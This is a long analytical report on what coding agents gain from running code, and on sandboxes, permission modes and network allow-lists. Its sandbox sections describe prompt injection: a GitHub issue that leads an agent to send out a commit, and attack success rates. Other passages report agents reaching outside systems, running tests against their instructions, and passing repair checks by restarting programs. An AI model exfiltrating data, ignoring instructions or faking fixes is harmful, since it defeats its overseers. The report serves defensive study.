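Execution raised GPT-4.1's score on clean tables by 81 points, far more than it added to bug fixing in any of the SWE-bench experiments. The reasoning models gained less because they could work through many of the sums in text, but that stops working as tables grow. These tables were about 8,000 tokens long. In a separate test of table size, accuracy without execution fell almost to zero at 16,000 tokens, while accuracy with execution stayed fairly stable. Newer models can probably manage longer tables, but a table of a million sales won't fit in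 a prompt.

Execution helped much less with contradictory entries. Gu and colleagues found that the models often applied standard clean-up code, such as deleting rows with missing values, without working out what was wrong, even though the prompt listed the kinds of fault to look for. A write-only assistant could write the same script for someone else to run, but a script can run without errors on contradictory data and still return the wrong number.

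### Showing the assistant only part of the data

A company that does not want to send its customers' records to a model has several ways to give the model information about the data without sharing the whole database.

| What the assistant gets | What it can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Column summaries | Ranges, missing values, common entries | Rare entries and how columns relate to each other |
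| Anonymised sample | The layout of real rows | Rare rows, and anything the anonymising tool rewrote |
| Synthetic data | Whether the code runs on the expected kind of input | Any oddity that its creator didn't know about |
| Read-only queries | Almost anything, one question at a time | Whatever the assistant doesn't think to ask |

The column summaries in *ReToolSQL* (2026) include the number of missing and distinct values, the minimum, average and maximum, the most frequent values and a few examples. For the shop's date column, the minimum would be `01/01/2025` and the maximum `31/12/2025`, because databases sort text alphabetically. Both look like day-first dates. The examples would be more useful, because about 30% of the rows contain a date that can't be day-first, and five random examples would include at least one such date 84% of the time. But if the till made only 1% of the sales,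 that chance would drop to 3%. Counting the distinct values in the month position would expose the problem in either case, because there would be more than 12.

Anonymising data can remove the detail that matters. A tool that replaces each date with a random one in a standard format would hide the shop's problem. Hiding names can also lower accuracy. Abedini and colleagues' system replaces sensitive table names, column names and values with symbols before sending a question to GPT-4.1. It then restores the names, runs the query inside the company and has a small local model correct it. Accuracy on the 300 questions was 55.7% with everything masked and 62.7% when the system masked only people's names, occupations and locations. GPT-4.1 scored 75.7% with the real names.

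Masking lowered accuracy by 20 points and still exposed some sensitive information. Under the stricter policy, the system found only 61% of the sensitive words in the questions, and GPT-4.1 could guess about a quarter of the words the system had masked.

An assistant can make synthetic data from the schema without seeing any real rows. But it would probably give every date the same format, so a query that wrongly assumes a single format would still pass its tests.

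Read-only queries reveal the most. The company should enforce read-only access through the database account's permissions, since Claude Code sometimes ran tests even when its prompt forbade it. It can also have the assistant query a copy of the database, so that a slow query doesn't delay customers. Neither measure keeps the data private, because the query results still go to the model. *PIMENTO* (2026) describes releasing answers under differential privacy, a method that typically adds random noise so that an answer reveals little about any one person. The December total would still be useful with a little noise, but a count of three badly formatted rows might not be.

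### Connecting the shop to a payment service

Programs use another company's service through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the service accepts. If the teapot shop wants to take card payments, an assistant can write most of the code from the payment company's documentation, but the documentation may not contain everything the assistant needs.

Each request has to carry a secret key, which proves that it comes from the shop. The documentation explains where to put the key. The first real request will show whether this shop's key has expired or lacks permission to issue refunds. The documentation doesn't cover either problem, and a well-run project doesn't keep the key in the repository.

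The service's replies may also contain undocumented fields, or leave a field empty when the documentation says it is always present. In *Using AI agents to build Stripe-Salesforce integrations faster*, the payment company Stripe describes asking Claude Code to connect Stripe's service to Salesforce, a system for managing customers. The agent couldn't work out from the public documentation how to handle authentication or translate incoming events.

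Most services have rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. An assistant can write code that waits and retries after a rejection, but whether the shop will hit the limit depends on its account and its traffic, particularly on the busiest day of the year.

Retries are riskier with payments than with most requests. Suppose the shop sends a £40 charge and gets no reply. The request may have failed, or the payment may have gone through and the reply been lost, in which case a second request could charge the customer twice. Many services solve this with an idempotency key, a unique label for each payment. If the same label arrives again, the service returns the first result instead of charging again. The code has to reuse the label when it retries, but code that creates a new label for each attempt will still pass any test in which no reply is lost.

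Some results arrive later as callbacks, which are requests that the service sends to the shop. A bank might confirm a payment after ten minutes. Callbacks can arrive in the wrong order or twice, so the shop must avoid sending two teapots for one payment. The code that handles callbacks often gets the least testing because a service usually can't reach a developer's laptop without special software.

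### Writing API requests from memory

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write API requests without documentation. Its 395 tasks cover the project-management tool Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and the messaging service Slack. The test software intercepted each request before it left the machine and compared it with the correct one.

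| Model | Correct when writing the whole request | Correct when given the web address and type of request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 77% |
| Code Llama 70B, the best open model | 30% | 40% |

For the open models that produced working code, between 14% and 39% of the web addresses weren't in the service's specification. These models are old, so current ones should get more addresses right from memory. Giving the model the documentation can also fix most of the errors without running any code. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) studies this remedy and a second one, restricting the model's output as it is generated.

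An agent working from memory can also write requests that are out of date but still work, so running them won't reveal the problem. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, agents consistently recommend an older and needlessly complex way to take payments because their training data contains many examples of it.

### Mocks, recordings and test accounts

Developers rarely test against a live payment service, because each test would move real money. They have several alternatives, which miss different errors.

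| Method | What it checks the code against | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Mock | Replies that the test's author made up | Any wrong belief the author has about the service |
| Recorded response | A real reply saved on an earlier occasion | Later changes to the service, and situations nobody recorded |
| Vendor test account | The vendor's own software, with pretend money | Problems with live keys, real traffic or real banks |
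| Contract test | A written format that requests and replies should follow | Values in the right format with the wrong meaning |

A write-only assistant can write mocks and contract tests for a CI server to run later, but it can't record a response from the live service or use a test account, because both require sending requests.

Suppose the payment service expects amounts in pence, and the assistant's code sends 40 for the £40 teapot. A mock that always replies "succeeded" won't catch the mistake. A contract test will also miss it, because 40 is a valid whole number. The test account may accept the request and report a successful payment of 40p, so the error can go unnoticed unless someone compares the amount charged with the price. Following the service's documentation would have prevented it.

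Mocks need particular care when the same assistant writes both the code and the test. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined over 1.2 million code changes from 2025 in 2,168 repositories and found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. It didn't establish how many of those mocks were harmful.

*Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, by Liang and Ho, tests what agents can do with a vendor test account. Liang and Ho built 11 coding environments with Stripe test keys and gave agents a terminal, a browser and a search tool for Stripe's documentation. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four tasks that involved both a server and a web page. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two sets of exercises about individual features. The agents' work also exposed several bugs in Stripe's documentation that an assistant relying on it could have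 copied into its code.

Some agents used the test account badly. After upgrading Stripe's library, they checked their work by requesting a customer who didn't exist, and took the resulting error as proof that the code worked. A more successful agent created test customers and then requested those. The benchmark has no version without test keys, so it can't show how much the keys contributed to the scores.

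Code that works in a test account may also do the wrong thing for the business. Stripe's *Reading the signals*, written by someone who reviews payment integrations for large customers, warns that AI-built integrations can work in a demonstration and look correct but still have gaps. A test account can show that a refund works, but not whether the shop should refund the delivery charge.

### Diagnosing faults in running systems

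Once the shop is open, a fault may appear only on its live servers. Finding the cause usually involves reading logs, settings and measurements, and using each result to decide where to look next. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work with agents that could read but not change anything. They created 754 faults in two demonstration applications, a shop and a train-ticket service, each made of many small programs that communicate over a network. They saved what the diagnostic tools would show for each fault, then let 11 models query the saved results.

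In one case, customers of the ticket service couldn't pay. An agent could ask which other programs the payment program relied on, find the order program among them and read its logs. The logs showed that the database was rejecting new entries because it was in read-only mode.

The best models identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78% of cases for the shop and 68% for the ticket service. The averages for all 11 models were 59% and 49%. The task was easier than real diagnosis because the models chose from a list of permitted answers. In about three cases in ten, GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all the supporting evidence. A developer who gets an answer with some of the evidence missing should ask for the rest before acting on it.

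Agents do worse when they have to search large amounts of raw data. OpenRCA, another benchmark, supplies tens of gigabytes of recorded logs and measurements. According to *DataTrace* (2026), even strong models solve well under half of its cases. The benchmark's own agent writes Python to search the data, but *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) found that it often skips some of the files and settles on the first anomaly it finds. In *EviRCA* (2026), fixed scripts extract the evidence and the model only interprets it. A company could run scripts like these itself and pass the output to a write-only assistant.

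### Diagnosis on a live system

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *SREGym* that saved data removes an important part of the job, probing a system and watching how it responds. In their benchmark, agents have to explain and then fix each of 90 faults in running applications. The table gives success rates without and with unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. Stratus is an agent made for this kind of work.

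| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without / with disturbances | Fault fixed, without / with | Both, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

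The disturbances lowered every agent's diagnosis score. Like the OpenRCA agent, these agents tended to blame the first plausible anomaly, and some ignored evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit.

One of the hardest faults was a retry storm. Clark and colleagues set a hotel-booking application to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. They sent it 3,000 requests a second, then briefly overloaded the processor. Requests timed out and the program retried them, so each second of traffic could produce 90,000 retries. These retries kept the system overloaded after the original problem had gone. No agent identified both the retry settings and the shortage of processing power in faults of this kind.

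Agents also failed on a fault that caused occasional disk read errors. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk's health or the operating system's messages. Both checks are read-only, so broader permissions wouldn't have helped.

### Reading from a live system and changing it

The fifth permission level covers both reading from live services and changing them, but a company can allow only reading. In Clark and colleagues' benchmark, between 60% and 72% of the agents' actions were commands that only read from the system, and the agents ran about 19 to 28 of these before trying their first fix.

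After diagnosing a fault, an assistant can often prepare the fix as an edit. For the retry storm, it could lower the number of retries in the settings file and leave a person to apply the change. That person would also have to check that the system recovers, since lowering the retries won't add processing power if the system is short of it.

Being able to change the system can also help agents diagnose faults. When their first diagnosis was wrong, agents still fixed 22% to 62% of the faults. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy without understanding the cause. At other times they saw that a fix had failed and formed a new theory. Without disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts at a fix after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. A failed attempt does little harm on a test system, but on the shop's live system it could interrupt payments.

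Read access has its own risks. Logs can contain customers' names or secret keys, and an attacker may be able to put misleading instructions in them by typing into a form. Vendors are already making read access easier. Stripe offers a plug-in that gives agents live account data. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents make 70% of the requests for API resources through Stripe's command-line tool.

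Write access can also make a fault look fixed when it isn't. Clark and colleagues report that repeatedly restarting programs was enough to pass 8 of 18 repair tasks in an earlier benchmark, ITBench, because it cleared the alert without removing the cause. On a real system, a restart can also erase evidence held only in the program's memory, which makes the fault harder to diagnose when it returns.

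## Can a person, a test server or a closed container do the running instead?

A company that doesn't want an assistant to run code freely on its developers' computers has three main alternatives. A developer can run the commands and paste back the output. A CI server can test each proposed change. Or the assistant can run code in a container that has no network access or can reach only allowed addresses.

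Suppose the shop sells a set of three teacups for £40. A test of the refund code fails because the refund for a returned set is £39.99 instead of £40.00. The assistant suspects a rounding error and adds a line that prints the refund for each cup. It then needs the output of one test run. The table compares three ways to get that output, with assumed delays for a medium-sized project.

| | Developer runs the command | CI server runs the tests | Assistant runs code in a container |
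|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per run | 2 minutes, or much longer if the developer is busy | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Human effort | Reading the command, running it and copying the output | None, if the server sends the results to the assistant | None once the container exists |
| Information returned | Whatever the developer pastes | Test results and logs | The full output of any command that works in the container |
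| Side effects still possible | Anything the developer's account can do | Anything the server's keys and network allow | Damage to files in the container, and requests to any allowed addresses |

### Relaying output by hand

In the first arrangement, the developer runs the test and pastes back the output, which shows three refunds of £13.33. The assistant changes the code so that the last cup gets the remaining £13.34, and the developer runs the test again. The two runs take about four minutes.

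Many tasks involve more runs than that. The agents in the public records that Lin and colleagues analysed ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, so a person relaying all the output would spend

8.8 × 2 minutes ≈ 18 minutes

on each task. Depending on the agent, the average would be anywhere from 4 to 38 minutes.

For ordinary bugs, most of that time would be wasted. Relaying would take about 29 hours over 100 tasks. If running code led to 1.25 more fixes, the average gain for Lin's commercial agents, each extra fix would take more than 23 hours of a developer's time. If it led to ten more, as it did for some of NVIDIA's models, each would take about three hours. It usually makes more sense to let the assistant finish a small fix and then run the tests once.

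The assistant can also save time by asking for several facts at once. For example, one script could print the refund amounts, the library versions and the database settings. This doesn't help when each question depends on the previous answer, as it often does in a difficult investigation.

People can lose information when they copy output. If the developer pastes only the line "1 failed", the assistant never sees the three amounts. But a developer can report things that aren't in any log, such as a refund button that is too small to press on a phone.

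The main weakness of relaying commands by hand is that they run with the developer's own permissions. If the developer's laptop can reach the production database, so can a badly written clean-up command, which wouldn't be possible in an offline container. Relaying by hand is therefore safer only if the developer notices dangerous commands before running them.

### Do people check the commands?

People often fail to refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them, according to an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50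 or more prompts.

Anthropic also gave the commands to its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks what Claude Code is about to do, and it blocked 89% of them. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making the reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers at work. They also only had to click a button. Someone who has to copy a command into a terminal might read it more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

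In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer checked the other 720 and denied 7. If its decisions were right, a person reviewing the same requests would have seen about 100 acceptable ones for each one worth refusing. At ten seconds each, the 720 requests would have taken two hours.

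Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox, which in effect lets it run anything. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although they may dislike the approach rather than see a danger in it. A company that wants human oversight may therefore get more of it by asking users to approve a few plans than by asking them to approve hundreds of individual commands.

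Developers also rarely watch agents work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers mostly reviewed code after the agent finished, and often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They tended to give agents small tasks, so there was little to watch. Still, if developers judge code mainly by test results, an assistant that delivers untested code leaves them without the evidence they normally use.

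Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using agents on their own projects in *The Work Behind Delegation*. Some did other things while the agent ran. One planned the next task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Developers who run commands for the assistant and relay the output lose this free time, because the assistant stops whenever it needs a command run.

### Letting the CI server run the tests

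With CI, the assistant submits the change that prints the three refunds, and the server builds the project and runs the tests. Ten minutes later, the log shows the amounts. The assistant submits the fix and waits another ten minutes. A task with 8.8 runs would take almost an hour and a half of waiting, but nobody has to be there if the results go straight back to the assistant.

A CI run often covers the whole test suite, so it may also show that the fix has broken the invoices, which a developer running only the refund test would miss. But each follow-up question means submitting again and waiting, so CI is much better for checking a finished change than for finding a fault.

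A failed CI run can also start an agent automatically. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected records of 635,886 agent sessions on GitHub between May 2025 and September 2026. A failed run of GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, started 1.9% of these sessions, or about 12,000. CI failures probably led to more, because developers can also ask for a repair by mentioning the agent in a comment on a pull request. Pull request comments that mention the agent started 29.5% of sessions.

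A CI server can undermine a ban on execution because it automatically tests every change, and a write-only assistant can put any code in a test. If the server holds the keys for releasing the shop's software, that code could read them and send them elsewhere. The team can keep those keys away from jobs that test unreviewed code. It can also have a developer approve each run, but that adds to the delay and relies on the developer to read the change properly.

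### Running code in a closed container

In a container, the assistant runs the refund test, reads the three amounts, corrects the code and runs the test again. The two runs take 40 seconds in total, so 8.8 runs would take about three minutes. The developer sees only the finished change and its test results.

Agents use the command line heavily when they have one. Sessions in AgentLogs each ran in a fresh sandbox and averaged 45.6 tool calls. File operations such as viewing, editing and searching made up 39.9% of the calls, and command-line activity 37.4%. That is about 17 command-line calls per session, or 29 per task, since many tasks took more than one session.

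Relaying 29 commands by hand would take almost an hour per task. A write-only assistant wouldn't need all of them, because the count includes routine Git commands and calls that only read the output of an earlier command. Richards and colleagues don't report how many calls ran tests. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's Copilot agent on public projects, so agents working on private company code may behave differently.

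A container limits the damage a mistake can do. If an agent deletes the whole project there, it deletes only a copy, and the team can make another from the repository. A sandbox on the developer's own computer offers less protection, because the agent usually edits the real project folder, which may contain work the developer hasn't saved to the repository. As of June 2026, Codex's local sandbox keeps the folder with the Git history read-only, so work already saved there should survive.

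Code in an offline container can't reach outside services, and the resulting network errors can be misleading. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user's tests failed because the container couldn't reach the Alpaca service. Another user got the same error after turning on access to a list of allowed addresses. Someone explained in a reply that some JavaScript programs need an extra setting to send their requests through the container's proxy, the program that passes on permitted traffic. An agent that doesn't know this may rewrite code that already works.

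### How the main products divide permissions

The table shows what three vendors' products let an assistant do in a typical new session and gives the date of the settings. Its sources are OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and documentation from Anthropic and GitHub.

| Product and date | What the assistant can do without asking a person | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's computer, June 2026 | Read files, and edit and run commands in the project folder | Off unless a person approves it |
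| Codex cloud, June 2026 | Edit files and run commands in a container at OpenAI | On during set-up, then off |
| Claude Code on a developer's computer, November 2026 | Edit files and run commands, with a second model reviewing riskier actions | Subject to the same review |
| Claude Code cloud, November 2026 | Edit files and run commands in a new virtual machine at Anthropic | Package indexes and other allowed addresses |
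| GitHub Copilot cloud agent, April 2026 | Edit files and run commands in a temporary sandbox | GitHub and a recommended list of addresses |

All five let the assistant run code and differ mainly in what that code can reach. Codex relies on the sandbox and asks a person before going outside it. Claude Code on a developer's computer relies more on the second model, though users can add a sandbox.

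None of these starting settings gives a company the write-only assistant described earlier. The nearest equivalent in Claude Code is its "accept edits" mode (November 2026), which can edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking, but asks before running most commands. Codex used to have an "untrusted" policy, which let the assistant edit files but made it ask before running anything except known safe commands. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had removed this policy by the end of August.

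A company can still build a write-only assistant by blocking the command-line tool. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a tool applies in every mode (November 2026). Such a rule is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt.

A read-only mode may still run commands. Claude Code's plan mode doesn't edit the project's source, but it can run commands to explore it once a person or the second model approves them (November 2026). Codex has a read-only profile that stops commands from changing files, according to OpenAI's *Permissions* (July 2026). If approval requests are also turned off, Codex can only read files (June 2026).

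These settings change quickly. In March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before every file edit and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on several plans started with automatic review instead, and by November this applied to terminal sessions on every plan. If a company relies on a product's defaults, an update may change who approves commands, so setting the mode centrally is safer.

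### Network access during set-up

Codex cloud separates installing software from working on the code. It creates a container, copies in the repository and runs the team's set-up script with full internet access. By default, it then turns off internet access before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments* (April 2026). The agent gets a working project but cannot download anything itself, much as with a prebuilt environment.

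Codex provides passwords and keys only during set-up and removes them before the agent starts (June 2026). The agent can't use them, but a malicious package that runs code during installation could, and it would also have an internet connection. An offline agent can't install such a package, but it can add its name to the project's list of dependencies, and the next set-up may then install it. Someone should review changes to that list before they reach the set-up script.

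Claude Code's cloud sessions (November 2026) instead let a team store a key outside the virtual machine, along with the addresses it is for. When the agent sends a request to one of those addresses, a proxy adds the key after the request has left the machine, so the agent can use the service without seeing the key. The key isn't added to requests from the set-up script.

### Lists of allowed addresses

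A list of allowed addresses lets an agent download packages while blocking most of the internet. It mainly guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the agent reads. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a GitHub issue that asks the agent to run a script and report the result. The script sends the project's latest commit to an outside server.

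Codex's ready-made list of allowed addresses for common dependencies would block that request, because the server isn't on it (May 2026). A team can also limit the agent to request types meant for fetching data. That would also block the script, but an attacker could still hide a little data in the address of an ordinary page request.

Large websites are a weak point in any such list. Codex's list includes `github.com`, where anyone can open an account, so an agent could send code to an attacker's account there. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a separate proxy handles GitHub and refuses programmatic requests about repositories outside the session (November 2026).

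A list of allowed addresses may not cover everything the agent uses. GitHub warns that Copilot's firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts from its command line (April 2026). The firewall doesn't cover set-up steps, or the servers that connect the agent to other tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, traffic from these connectors also bypasses the list (November 2026). An agent could therefore still post to a company's Slack channels through a connector, even if the company blocked every outside address.

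OpenAI combines these methods for its own staff. Its network policy lets Codex contact expected addresses, blocks known unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. People therefore make far fewer decisions than if they had to approve every command.

### What restrictions prevent and what they cost

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems, in some cases through misconfigured test environments. These incidents are a reason both to restrict what agents can reach and to check that the restrictions work. A team can test a container by trying to contact a forbidden address from inside it before giving it to an agent.

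Network access matters most when an agent reads text from strangers. Anthropic commissioned a test in July 2026 in which agents with a browser faced 72 attacks, ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access in Codex, 19.0% of the attempts succeeded. With OpenAI's automatic reviewer, 5.8% did. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The test doesn't show how either company's models would do in an offline container, where a compromised agent would have no direct way to send data out.

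None of the three arrangements replaces code review, because harmful code can pass its tests in an offline container and still do damage once the program is released.

How much a restriction matters depends on the task. An offline container gives an assistant nearly all the feedback it needs to fix a rounding error, refactor code or speed up a slow loop, provided the dependencies are already installed. A ban on all execution removes that feedback, which matters little for many ordinary bugs but a lot when setting up a difficult project. Blocking only the network mainly affects tasks that involve new dependencies, upgrades or outside services.

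For outside services, a team can often allow access to one address instead of the whole internet. If the shop's refunds go through a payment company, the assistant could have access to only that company's test server. It could then check whether the server accepts a refund of £13.34, which no offline test can show. The API key should belong to a test account, because the assistant can use a live key to refund the wrong customer even if it can't see the key.

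## How much routine developer work can an assistant do if it cannot run code?

An assistant that can't run code can probably draft most of what developers ask a coding agent for, but it can finish only a small part of that work alone. In this section, "drafting" means producing an answer or a change worth checking. "Finishing with help" means that a developer or a CI server runs the checks and the work turns out to be ready to use. "Finishing alone" means that the work is ready to use and nobody needs to run anything.

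The estimate also depends on whether routine work is measured in requests or hours, which can't be added or averaged together. A developer can send an agent twenty requests in the morning and then spend the afternoon in meetings, which add hours but no requests.

### What developers ask agents to do

The best public data on requests comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The developers had installed a tool from the company Entire that logs each session and links it to the resulting code. The sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts, and a language model labelled each by its main purpose. The table uses the data as of September 2026.

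| Purpose of the prompt | Share of prompts | What a write-only assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand existing code | 18.2% | Answer, usually without needing a run |
| Git operations, such as committing a change | 12.6% | Write the commit message or the commands |
| Create new code | 12.1% | Draft the code |
| Debug | 12.1% | Draft a fix, if the files or the prompt contain enough information |
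| Refactor, write tests or connect systems | 13.5% | Draft most of the changes |
| Other | 31.5% | Unclear |

Requests to understand code or write new code make up 30.3% of prompts. This is a cautious minimum for the share an assistant can draft without running code, because it can nearly always produce something useful for these requests from the project's files. Adding debugging, refactoring, tests and connections raises the share to 55.9%. This is a reasonable estimate but not a strict minimum, because the "test" label also covers requests to measure performance or confirm that something works, which the assistant can't do without running code.

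The large "other" group makes it impossible to set a tight upper limit. The labelling model saw each prompt without the conversation around it, so a reply such as "yes, do the second one" would probably count as "other" even if it approved a new feature. If the assistant could draft a response to all of these prompts, the total would be 87%. If they divide in the same way as the labelled ones, it would be

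55.9% / 68.5% ≈ 82%

Whether an assistant can use Git depends on how the company enforces its ban on running code. Committing a change doesn't in itself run the project's code, so a write-only assistant could be allowed to do it. But a company that enforces the ban by blocking the command line usually blocks Git too. Allowing Git can also let code run despite the ban, because many teams set up their repositories so that each commit starts a script.

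### From drafts to finished work

Most questions about existing code can be answered without running it, so an assistant can finish most of that 18.2% on its own. If it can also use Git, the share rises to 30.8%. Both figures are slightly too high, because some questions are about how the program behaves with real data, and some answers will be wrong.

New code, fixes and refactorings don't count as tasks the assistant can finish alone. Many would work, but the developer doesn't know which ones until somebody runs them.

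To estimate how much the assistant can finish with help, we can borrow from the bug-fixing experiments, in which agents without execution resolved 77% to 99% as many issues as the same models with it. Applying those rates to the 37.7% of prompts that ask for code, fixes, refactoring, tests or connections, and adding the questions about code, gives

0.77 × 37.7% + 18.2% ≈ 47%

0.99 × 37.7% + 18.2% ≈ 56%

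The next table puts the estimates together.

| Outcome | Share of all prompts, counting none of "other" | If "other" divides like the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, counting only understanding and new code | 30% | 44% |
| Draft, counting all requests for code or explanations | 56% | 82% |
| Finish, with someone else running the checks | 47–56% | 69–81% |
| Finish alone, without Git | 18% | 27% |
| Finish alone, with Git | 31% | 45% |

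The figures for finishing with help are relative to an agent that can run code, so a write-only assistant would finish 47% to 56% of requests only if such an agent finished all of them. Agents in SWE-chat fell well short of that. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts, and only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit.

The calculation also assumes that bug fixes are a fair guide to other work. They may be a fair guide to small refactorings, but less so to large features, where small errors add up.

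The labels are uncertain, so each share could easily be wrong by a few percentage points. On 100 test prompts, the labelling model agreed with the final human label 76% of the time. Even two of the researchers agreed with each other on only 68 of 90 prompts.

### What agents do when they can run code

Baumann and colleagues also sorted the agents' two million tool calls. About 52% only read, searched, edited or managed files, 5.9% built or ran code, and 1.6% were network commands such as downloads. Another 15.7% were miscellaneous terminal commands, some of which start containers or services, so the share that executed something could be well above 6%.

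Even 5.9% is about 117,000 commands, or one for every two prompts and 6.5 per session. If relaying the output of each command by hand took two minutes, a developer would spend 13 minutes per session doing it. Some of this relaying would be unnecessary, since the category includes small helper scripts that have little to do with the project.

OpenAI's data on Codex use gives a rough check on these figures. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that during one week in June 2026, Codex used at least one tool in 60.3% of its turns and replied with text alone in the other 39.7%. A suggestion-only assistant could have written most of those text replies if it had the same conversation to work from. However, some of them may have relied on test output from an earlier turn, and many Codex users aren't developers.

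The Codex data look less favourable to an assistant that can't run anything. Johnston and colleagues sorted requests into categories such as code implementation, code understanding and engineering operations. Engineering operations covers managing repositories, building and releasing software, setting up environments, running scheduled jobs and investigating faults in production. Most of that work needs commands, a network connection or access to a live service.

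In companies where OpenAI could identify users' job titles, engineering operations accounted for the largest share of the text Codex generated for most seniority levels. SWE-chat has no matching label, so its "other" group may include some of this work. An assistant that cannot run code would therefore be able to do a smaller share of the work if we measured it by the amount of text generated rather than the number of requests.

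Counting requests also gives a one-line correction the same weight as a new application, and large requests are becoming more common. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A language model estimated those times, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

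### Where developers' hours go

A survey of developers at SAP shows how much of the working week an assistant could affect. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) asked them to estimate their weekly hours. In the 21 usable answers, writing code took up 29.0% of the week, meetings 17.5%, debugging 13.9% and running tests 10.3%.

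Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024 for *Time Warp* (2025). The developers reported spending about 12% of their week on communication and meetings, 11% on coding, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing systems and 5% on reviewing other people's code. These figures come from a box plot, so they are probably medians, which needn't add up to 100%.

Coding takes up much less of the week in the Microsoft survey partly because Kumar and colleagues divided the work into 16 activities, listing new features, refactoring, writing tests and documentation separately. An assistant could help with all of these, so the 11% for coding understates the share of work it could draft.

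Amdahl's law describes how much faster a program can get when only part of it improves, and it also applies to a developer's working week. The next table shows the most a developer's output could rise if an assistant did each kind of work instantly and perfectly.

| Work the assistant takes over | SAP: share of week / maximum speedup | Microsoft: share of week / maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 29% / 1.41× | 11% / 1.12× |
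| Writing code and debugging | 43% / 1.75× | 20% / 1.25× |
| Writing code, debugging and running tests | 53% / 2.14× | Not asked |

A write-only assistant can draft work in the first two rows, but someone else still has to run the tests. It will fall well short of these limits because developers have to describe what they want and read the result. The rest of the week has little to do with execution. For example, even an agent that can run any code can't attend a meeting to agree on the shop's refund policy.

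None of the coding time counts as work the assistant can finish alone. The surveys don't measure how much of that time developers spend reading code, which is the part the assistant could most often complete without running code.

### Which way the estimates are biased

The developers in SWE-chat and the Codex data knew that their agents could run commands, and this shaped what they asked for. With a write-only assistant, they would have little reason to type "run the tests and push the change" and might ask for more explanations instead. Johnston and colleagues cite research which found that nearly half of all ChatGPT prompts asked for information or advice, whereas people mostly use Codex to get work done. So a company that switched to a write-only assistant would probably see a larger share of requests that the assistant can handle, because developers would stop making the others.

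The share of requests the assistant can finish is therefore a poor measure of what the company would lose. If developers did the awkward jobs themselves and asked only for explanations, the assistant could finish nearly every request and still save very little time.

The samples have other weaknesses:

- SWE-chat covers 589 users of public repositories who chose to share their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. If a developer abandoned everything an agent produced, the session may be missing altogether.
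- The Codex figures come from the company that sells Codex, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out.
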